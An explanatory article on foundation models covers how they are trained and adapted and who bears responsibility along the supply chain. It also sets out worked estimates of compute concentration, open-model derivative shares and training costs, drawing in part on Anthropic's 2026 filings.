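# Foundation models: training by a few firms, adaptation by many, and who is responsible for what

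## What a foundation model is and how products are made from it

A foundation model is a machine-learning model that one organisation trains on a large, varied body of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The best-known examples are the large language models behind chatbots, but developers also build foundation models for images, video, protein structures and robots. A company that wants a tool for summarising contracts no longer has to train its own model, because it can take an existing one and add its own data, instructions and software. The finished product therefore tends to have several makers, and often none of them controls or even sees all of it.

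### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A foundation model is a neural network, which consists of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and a model with 70 billion parameters is essentially a file of 70 billion such numbers. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word.

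Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, sets the model's parameters. The network guesses the missing part of a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely next time. Some models fill in blanks in the middle of a sentence, but most of today's language models predict the next token. In both cases the right answer is already in the original text, so nobody has to label the data and a developer can use trillions of tokens. For leading models, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

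Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a large collection of radiology images. Developers normally fine-tune their own models before release so that they follow instructions. A downstream firm, which builds on a developer's model, can then fine-tune it again. The model the firm starts from is called its base model. Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. A product also includes more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

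Engineers count computing work in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, so FLOP measure an amount of work and not the speed of a chip, which comes in FLOP per second. Two rules of thumb, set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), turn the size of a model into FLOP:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

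As a token passes through the network, each weight multiplies an input and the product is added to a running sum, so the forward pass takes two operations per weight. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each weight and with each layer's inputs. The derivation in *CWM* (2025), a technical report from Meta, shows that these two calculations together take about twice the work of the forward pass, or four more operations per weight. Training therefore takes about six operations per weight for each token, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on how models scale, still uses this factor of 6.

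An invented example makes the sizes concrete. A medical-software firm takes a base model of 70 billion parameters, which its developer pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The firm fine-tunes it on 150 million tokens of its own and then serves 100 million tokens a day to its customers. Pretraining the base model took

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Fine-tuning takes 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, if the firm goes through its data once and updates every parameter rather than a small added set. Serving the model for a day takes 2 × 70 billion × 100 million = 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. At that rate, inference would take more than 1,200 years to use as much compute as pretraining.

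How good is the shortcut? There happens to be a real model of this size to check it against. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, counted its training operation by operation and arrived at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, 7% above the shortcut's figure. Nearly all of the difference is attention, the step in which the network compares each token with others in the text. With 80 layers, an internal width of 8,192 and training sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention adds 12 × 80 × 8,192 × 4,096, or about 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, to the 4.2 × 10^11 that the 6-FLOP rule gives. (The derivation in *CWM* would halve this, since a language model of this kind compares a token only with earlier ones.)

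*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, leaves attention out of its compute estimates because it typically takes under 10% of the total. Attention takes a much larger share with long inputs. For the last token of a 65,536-token text, the longest that Apertus supports, it takes about 1.7 × 10^11 FLOP, against 1.4 × 10^11 for everything else. A firm that feeds whole patient histories into its model could therefore underestimate the compute it needs if it uses the 2-FLOP rule alone. The rules also apply only to the parameters that a token passes through, which in some designs are a fraction of the model's total.

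### One model for many tasks

For most of the history of machine learning, each task had its own model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how builders came to share more across tasks. From the 1990s they shared learning algorithms, but for harder tasks specialists still wrote code to pick out the features that mattered in an image or a sentence. After about 2010, with deep learning, they also shared network designs, and the networks learned the features in training. Teams still usually trained a new network for each task. At the end of 2018 Google introduced BERT, a language model, and builders began to share the trained model itself. Within about two years, nearly every leading system in language processing was adapted from BERT or one of a handful of other models.

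Before foundation models, computer-vision researchers had for years pretrained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned them for other tasks. But people had to label the photographs, and the expense limited how far pretraining could go. Self-supervision, which takes the answers from the data itself, removed that limit. The models that followed are so expensive that each needs many uses to recoup its cost, as *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out. Their developers therefore have good reason to want others to build on them.

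Bommasani and colleagues summed up the significance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenisation. Emergence means that a system's behaviour arises from training rather than being explicitly built in. Their example was GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, compared with its predecessor's 1.5 billion. It could take on a new task from a written description in the prompt, an ability that nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated. Homogenisation means that more and more applications use the same methods and, by now, the same few models. Improvements and flaws in a shared model can therefore affect everything built on it at once. They worried most about the combination of emergence and homogenisation, because it is hard to protect a thousand products from the faults of a shared model when nobody can list those faults in advance.

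*Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021), a response to the Stanford work, distinguishes the homogenisation of models from the homogenisation of outcomes, where the systems built on them all teach, grade or decide alike. Similar models make similar outcomes plausible but do not prove that they will occur. Adaptation might remove the similarity, and only tests of adapted models can show whether it does.

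### The name and its critics

The term "foundation model" comes from the same publication, written by more than 100 people around a new research centre at Stanford and released in August 2021. *Reflections on Foundation Models* (Bommasani and Liang, 2021) describes how the group chose it. They considered "large language model" too narrow, since the class includes models of images and proteins, and thought "pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. They also considered "platform model", "inframodel" and "pluripotent model", among others, and held a tournament after several weeks of debate. "Foundation" won because a foundation comes first, is of little use until somebody builds on it, and needs to be sound. They avoided "foundational" because they thought it implied that the models provided the basic principles of AI.

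Many people still drew that implication. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, accepted the practice of training big generic models and fine-tuning them, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014, but he rejected the suggestion that language models could be the basis of AI research as a whole. He favours the view that intelligence grows out of perceiving and acting in a physical world, and he called models trained only on text "castles in the air". Bommasani and Liang replied that the category was never limited to text, and that some foundation models were already trained on images and video.

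*Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) objected to the label for a reason closer to the concerns of people building products. Programmers can write a word processor because the operating system beneath it stores and retrieves files with near-perfect reliability. Pretrained models, the paper argued, lacked that reliability, so the label was misleading. Some of its evidence is now out of date. It called the models "lousy at arithmetic" and saw no natural way to connect them to databases, but in July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and connecting a model to outside tools and data is now routine. The complaint about reliability has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists fabricated information and misleading advice among current failures, at rates too high for many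 high-stakes settings.

The name also drew a political objection. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on large language models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute called the new name for the same technology "an attempt at erasure", because anyone searching for the new term would miss that history. Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reports her remarks and the reply from Percy Liang, the centre's director, that the group had never called these good foundations and that "in fact, they are shaky foundations". Bommasani and Liang later accepted that the name might obscure earlier criticism, but they thought it also made that criticism more important.

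The term stuck, though "general-purpose AI model" is the main alternative in policy writing. Its critics were right that it makes the technology sound better than it is. But the people who coined it cared most about conveying that the model is unfinished, and that does describe how the industry works. The trouble over responsibility starts there, because often one developer begins a model and another finishes it.

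### From chip maker to end user

The chip makers are at the far end of the chain. Companies such as NVIDIA and AMD design the chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML supplies the machines that print them. These companies control how much hardware exists and who gets it first, but they normally know little about what runs on it once they have sold it.

Most other firms use those chips through cloud owners such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which rent out computing, storage and networks. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) judge in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that nearly all AI products depend on such firms. A cloud owner sets prices, capacity and security terms. It can see how much computing a customer uses without having to know the purpose.

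The developer decides more than anyone else. It chooses the training data (often with help from labelling companies such as Scale AI), runs the pretraining, tests the model and sets the terms of use. It also knows the most about the model, including unpublished test results. How much it can see of later use depends on how it releases the model. With hosted access, requests run on the developer's servers or a partner's, so one of them can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and run them elsewhere, and the developer can neither monitor that use nor recall the model.

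Open weights usually travel through a model hub, a website that stores models for others to download. Hugging Face, the largest, counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone in August 2026, according to the latest version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A hub can count downloads and remove a model from its pages, but it cannot monitor what people do with the model on their own machines. The Qwen count therefore excludes private adaptations, including the medical firm's, and does not show how many of the published models are used.

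Downstream firms build products from these models. Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, combines models from several developers with its own instructions and software, and Notion runs a feature of its workplace app on Anthropic's Claude. Such a firm picks the base model, the fine-tuning data, the filters and the interface, and it hears from users when something goes wrong. What it knows about how the base model was made depends on what the developer discloses, which can be very little even when the weights are open. Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that open-weight releases often reveal hardly anything about the training data beyond the number of tokens. The medical firm could have all 70 billion parameters on its own disks and still not know which medical texts the model was trained on. Apertus is an exception, since its developers also published the scripts that rebuild its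 training data.

End users decide what to ask and whether to trust the answer. Hopkins and colleagues note that these users have a limited view of the work upstream. A large customer, such as a hospital group, can still press its suppliers in ways that a single patient cannot.

One firm may hold several of these places in the chain. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains models and offers them to users through its search engine. Alibaba gives away Qwen weights and also charges customers to run the same models on its cloud. Even Hugging Face is among the 36 model developers with which Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) began their search for business ties in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used some 13,000 public documents to assemble a network of about 9,700 organisations. They prefer "network" to "chain" because many of the links run in both directions or in circles. For instance,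 users' data flows back to developers, and companies invest in their own customers. The map is densest around the big developers, where the search started, and it misses unannounced deals.

Responsibility depends a good deal on how many stages of the supply chain a firm handles. A company that both trains a model and sells the finished product can trace a fault from a user's complaint back to the training data. When separate firms do this work, the fault has to be traced across companies, and *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that poor communication between them lets a flaw in one model update spread to countless products. If the medical firm's software misstates a dose, the firm can check whether the error came from its own 150 million tokens or from the instructions it wrote around the model. But the error may just as well come from the 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which the firm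 can only ask the developer about unless the developer has opened that data.

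## Measuring how concentrated training and adaptation are

How concentrated the training and adaptation of foundation models look depends on what one counts. At the end of 2025, five companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power, but the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of it. Between 2021 and 2024, downloads of open-weight models spread from a few American companies to thousands of smaller publishers. Yet by early 2026, most new adaptations of open language models started from one family, Alibaba's Qwen.

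### Who owns the chips

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip stocks from company disclosures, analysts' reports and press coverage. The five owners are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025.

Chips differ in speed, so Epoch converts them all into H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance also depends on the workload, so the unit is only a rough measure of useful work.

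The count covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. The count leaves out chips smuggled into China past export controls. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be months before the chip is running. Smaller owners, grouped as "Other", hold a significant minority of the total. These gaps make the exact percentage doubtful, but they would have to be very large to overturn the finding that five companies own most of the world's AI compute.

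### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic use a great deal of compute but own very little of it. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, reportedly with much of its capacity under long-term contracts. Anthropic rents mostly from Amazon and Google. The ownership figures count all of these rented chips as belonging to the suppliers.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, has a parent company that owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but DeepMind has to share it. Google puts about half of its machine-learning compute into its cloud business and needs some of the rest for search and advertising. Meta's laboratory likewise has to share chips with the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. Some developers rent compute from their rivals. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX,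 agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives estimates of the AI chips five developers were using in December 2025. The table's last two columns are calculated from Epoch's medians.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five | Share squared, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
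| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | 2,219 |

The evidence is better for some of these developers than for others. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how many Nvidia chips that much power would run. A second estimate in the same document, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, is 1.64 million, which is close to the first.

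Anthropic's figure is less certain. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch suggests several possible explanations for the gap, including that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip.

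The main uncertainty for DeepMind and Meta is how their parent companies divide the chips. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind could therefore easily be an error, while SpaceXAI's fifth place seems fairly reliable.

These figures also cover more than training. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers and about half for research and development, which includes training. The table is therefore a better measure of who has the capacity to train large models than of who is training them.

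The five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, even with inference included. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, recommender systems, and models for video, biology and robotics.

The total is also uncertain because new chips take time to install. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million were. Epoch's September medians add up to 31% of the chips sold, 38% of the 16 million or 51% of the 12 million. "Less than half" is therefore likely but not certain.

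This may not stay true for long. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the total and their share kept growing by a third each year, it would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and its own analysis gives a reason to doubt it, since the two companies can outgrow the industry only while others still have chips to rent to them.

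### Putting concentration into one number

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with half the market adds 2,500 points, while ten firms with 5% each add a total of 250.

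For Epoch's five medians the sum is

28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,200.

The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated. But the score here is high mostly because the calculation includes only five firms. Five firms of equal size would score 2,000, so the differences in size between these developers add only about 200 points.

The calculation treats the five as the whole market, although other users have most of the chips. With 16 million H100-equivalents as the total, OpenAI's share drops from 28.4% to 10.9%, SpaceXAI's drops to 3.8%, and the five together contribute only about 325 points to the index. The other users' contribution depends on their sizes, which nobody has estimated. If they are all very small, the index stays near 325. Even if the remaining compute belonged to users as large as OpenAI, the index would be only about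 970.

Errors in the estimates affect the index much less. If DeepMind's true figure is at the top of its range, the index for the five rises from about 2,200 to about 2,450.

Ownership is very probably more concentrated than use. Five owners hold 71% between them, so the score for ownership must be at least 1,008, the value if each held an equal 14.2%. Google holds more than that, so the score is higher.

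Which market to use depends on the problem. If the concern is the price of renting chips, the relevant market is the chips' owners. If the concern is who can train the most capable models, it makes sense to exclude advertising systems, because they are no substitute for a leading laboratory. But even that narrower market would have to include the Chinese developers and the laboratories inside Microsoft and Amazon, which are all missing from the table, so the 2,200 is too high for that market as well.

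### Who publishes the open models that people download

No comparable estimate exists for the firms that adapt models. The best substitute is the record of downloads at Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face, and the team had access to internal logs that outsiders cannot see.

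Raw download counts include many repeat downloads, so the team counted at most one download per user per day for each model. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6% of the total.

For many of their comparisons, Longpre and colleagues also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, the automatic tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, repeatedly download one small old model.

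They also had to decide whether to credit each download of an adapted model to whoever published the adaptation or to the developer of the base model, and they did some of their analyses each way.

Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, was then released, and thousands of people began to publish their own adapters and fine-tuned versions of it. By 2025, the three companies had only a marginal share. The share held by companies of all kinds fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while that of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

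Concentration then began to rise again. Among models released in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads. China's share (17.1%) passed that of the United States (15.8%) for the first time.

The most popular publisher that year, however, was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It converts other developers' models into formats that run more efficiently, and had not trained a major base model itself. Together with two similar publishers, comfy and mlx-community, it accounted for more than 22% of downloads. Much of this work is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of accuracy.

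These repackagers make it harder to say who is responsible, because if the medical firm takes its base model from one of them, it runs a file that the original developer did not make and may not have tested. Crediting base-model developers instead removes the repackagers from the figures.

Over the same period, models whose training data was disclosed and available fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. More people can now publish a version of a model, but they often know less about the data used to train it.

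No single model has a large share of downloads. Among models released in the year to August 2025, the ten most popular accounted for about 13% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data, while the ten most popular publishers accounted for about 53%. Still, Longpre and colleagues report that 49.6% of all downloads went to 2,875 models, about 0.15% of those on the Hugging Face hub. These are the models that made the top 200 in at least one week. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, accounted for the same 49.6%, which is probably a mistake.

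A later Hugging Face report, from August 2026, showed even greater concentration. According to theCUBE Research, it found that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads. These figures are weak evidence of market power, because anyone can upload a model for free and most uploads get few, if any, users. A hub could hold millions of neglected models and still have plenty of competition among the ones people use.

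### Which models people build on

Derivative models, the published adaptations of other models, are a more direct sign of which developers the rest depend on. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen. That was 2.6 times Meta's total, which puts Meta at about 58,000. Google had 82,506. Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantised copies and copies ready for fine-tuning, many of them made from Qwen, came third, ahead of Meta. By the end of November the Qwen count had passed 170,000, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026).

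These totals depend heavily on how a derivative is defined. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family but over 200,000 models with a Qwen tag. Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August. That was about twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model has built on both the copy and the original, so whoever counts derivatives must decide whether to assign the result to one or both.

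Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used a stricter test. They tracked about 1,500 leading open language models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and small models that only sort or search text. They counted a derivative if it listed one of the tracked models as its base, had more than five downloads and was not just a conversion to another file format. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

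By itself, Qwen's 69% share in February adds 4,761 points to the concentration index. That month may have been unusual, since Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 models then. But Lambert and Brand put Qwen's usual share since May 2025 at 40% or more, and even 40% would add 1,600 points. Either way, the choice of base model for published language models looks much more concentrated than the use of chips.

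Shares of new derivatives have also changed quickly. Mistral, a French developer, had 57% in December 2023. Meta peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. So far, a large share in one year has not guaranteed a large share two years later, at least while developers can switch to another free model. But products already built on the old model keep whatever faults it had.

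An overall share can also be a poor guide to a particular firm's options. Much of Qwen's lead in downloads comes from small models. Among models with 50 to 100 billion parameters, the range the medical firm is considering, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had the most downloads by May 2026, at 21.6 million. Five of the top ten models in that range were Meta's and three were Qwen's. Above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek led with 47% of downloads.

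### What downloads fail to show

The medical firm could download its base model once, fine-tune it privately and process 100 million tokens a day. After a year it would have processed 36.5 billion tokens, but the public figures would show one download and no derivatives. A programmer whose test script downloaded the same model every night would add 365 downloads in that year, even under the rule of one per user per day.

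Lambert and Brand note that cloud companies also keep their own copies of popular models, so many customers may share a single download. Other people use different hubs, such as ModelScope. Both practices make the hub's download count understate real use, while automated scripts inflate the count, particularly for small models. One small model for searching text, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, according to news.baeke.info (2026). That is 70% of the total Longpre and colleagues found for all models on the hub over five years, after removing repeats.

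Tokens processed would be a better measure of use, but little public data on them is available. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers, gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for its ten busiest open models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens these models processed, and Xiaomi had 27.2%, from a model it had released the month before. Meta's share was zero, although it ranked second to Qwen in cumulative downloads.

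Lambert and Brand conclude that the available measures of use correlate strongly with downloads and show the same trends. Their figures for countries, where China leads in both use and downloads, fit this conclusion much better than their figures for companies. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited set of users and models and attracts people looking for models they cannot easily get elsewhere. Neither source is enough to establish which open model people use most.

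Download and derivative counts also leave out most of the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their most capable models only through hosted access. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Qwen's 69% is therefore a share of new, published adaptations of open language models, a small part of what people build on foundation models. A company that writes its own instructions for Claude or GPT and sells the result does not appear in these counts, however many customers it has.

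## Working out what training costs and why few firms pay it

Renting the chips to pretrain the medical firm's base model would cost about $11 million at ordinary prices, a sum that thousands of companies could raise. But few firms train leading models, because the research behind a good training run costs far more than the run itself. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026.

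### The cost of one run

A developer that rents its chips pays

cost = training compute ÷ useful FLOP per chip-hour × price per chip-hour.

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $2.50 an hour. The base model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 4.4 million chip-hours and would cost $10.9 million. On 10,000 chips, the run would last about 18 days. The table shows the same calculation for the medical firm's own work and for a run of 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in some AI laws.

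| Job | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving 100 million tokens (one day) | 1.4 × 10^19 | 10 | $24 | $19 |
| Fine-tuning on 150 million tokens | 6.3 × 10^19 | 44 | $109 | $88 |
| Pretraining the base model | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $10.9 million | $8.8 million |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 | 69 million | $174 million | $139 million |

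The rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second is about 40% of the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data from memory and from each other, and because hardware fails during long runs. A team that manages only 30% pays a third more for the same computation. Newer chips are faster but also rent for more, so the useful comparison is the price of completed computation, here $1.74 per 10^18 FLOP. Google's TPUv7, for example, has a peak 2.3 times the H100's. If it ran at the same fraction of its peak, it would be cheaper to use at any rent below $5.75 an hour.

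OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which gives a rough check on the hourly price. If its capacity quadrupled at a steady rate over the year to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI had about 940,000 on average and paid just under $2 per hour for each. Customers who are small or in a hurry would probably pay more. At $4 an hour, the base model would cost $17.5 million and the 10^26 run $278 million.

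The two small figures in the table are too low for a real product. A model generates text one token at a time, so chips often sit idle while data arrives from memory, and the firm also has to keep chips ready for busy hours. The $109 covers only a single pass through the data and no failed attempts. Even so, the firm would probably spend far more on the people who prepare the medical text and check the results than on chips.

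### Why final runs are a small part of the bill

Developers rarely reveal what they spend, but Anthropic had to when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of the year and spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. R&D computing, which includes experiments and failed runs as well as each model's final training, cost $9.7 billion, or 80% of the two computing costs combined.

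At $174 million each, $9.7 billion would pay for 56 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, stated that most Claude models released that year took under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as adding that many used "considerably less". According to the post, Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

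Even if Anthropic completed ten runs of 10^26 FLOP in those six months, or one run of 10^27, the cost would be $1.7 billion, or 18% of its R&D compute spending. If Anthropic paid twice the assumed price for its chips, the share would be 36%. The timing does not match exactly, since some of the money went into models released later, but final runs would have to be much larger than Kaplan's statement suggests to take up most of the budget.

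Much of the rest presumably goes on experiments. Researchers think of changes to the data, the network design or the training method, and most ideas have to be tried before anyone knows whether they work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process, borrowed from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R and D compute)^0.45.

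Doubling both compute and labour doubles the rate of progress, while doubling compute alone raises it by 37% and doubling labour alone by 46%. The exponents behind these figures are assumptions, but they show why a developer whose researchers become more productive, for instance because AI writes their code, has good reason to buy more chips for them.

Small experiments are also an unreliable guide to large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small scale but become more valuable as training compute grows. In his made-up example, a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25. A team that could afford only the small test might well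 discard the design.

Published estimates of a model's cost usually leave all of this out and count only the final run, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence*. The $130 million that Epoch AI estimated for Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would have had to spend to build such a model. Research budgets have grown a great deal since then. Anthropic's whole computing bill was $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

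### What long-term commitments do to risk

A developer can rent chips at short notice or sign multi-year contracts, and Anthropic does both. Its operating result went from a profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed $2.0 billion of accounting charges for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

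The long contracts are cheaper per hour, but Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not it uses the chips. If a committed chip-hour costs $2 and a short-term one costs $3 (invented prices), the commitment saves money only if the developer uses more than two-thirds of the hours it has paid for. A developer that expects fast growth will want to commit, but if the growth does not come, it can't cut this cost as it could have with short-term contracts.

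By early November 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. They were spread over roughly two decades, and nearly all were for compute and infrastructure. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that Anthropic could not cancel $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion committed in seven of the contracts. Its customers had committed to much less. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

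Anthropic is trying to pass some of this risk on to its business customers. Kahn reports that it offers them lower token prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. A downstream firm that signs takes on a smaller version of the same risk and is less free to switch when a better or cheaper model comes out.

So far investors have been willing to fund the rest. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. According to *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it offered 801 million new shares in November at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute for leading developers. That may be right for a company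 whose revenue grew fourteenfold in a year. A newcomer without such revenue would struggle to sign contracts of this size and would have to do its research on the more expensive short-term chips.

### The argument that scale leads to concentration

Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into three parts. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, fine-tuning adds a smaller fixed cost for each area of use, and running the model costs comparatively little per request. The average cost of a request therefore falls as the developer serves more of them.

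Anthropic's figures show how strong the effect can be. If its spending on R&D compute stayed at $9.7 billion and the cost of serving customers rose in proportion to sales, doubling its sales would cut its computing cost per token sold by 40%. A rival with the same R&D compute budget and half of Anthropic's current sales would pay 80% more per token than Anthropic does now, and could lose money charging the same prices.

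Foundation models also have economies of scope, which means one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. A developer that already serves programmers can serve hospitals with the same pretrained model, so its revenue from hospitals has to cover only the cost of adaptation. A firm that pretrained a model for hospitals alone would have to recover the cost of pretraining from them too.

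Korinek and Vipra go on to argue that if the fixed cost of a competitive model grows faster than the market, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. They cite estimates that spending on compute for frontier models had grown about threefold a year. But the market was growing too, and in 2024 they could not tell whether the cost or the market would grow faster.

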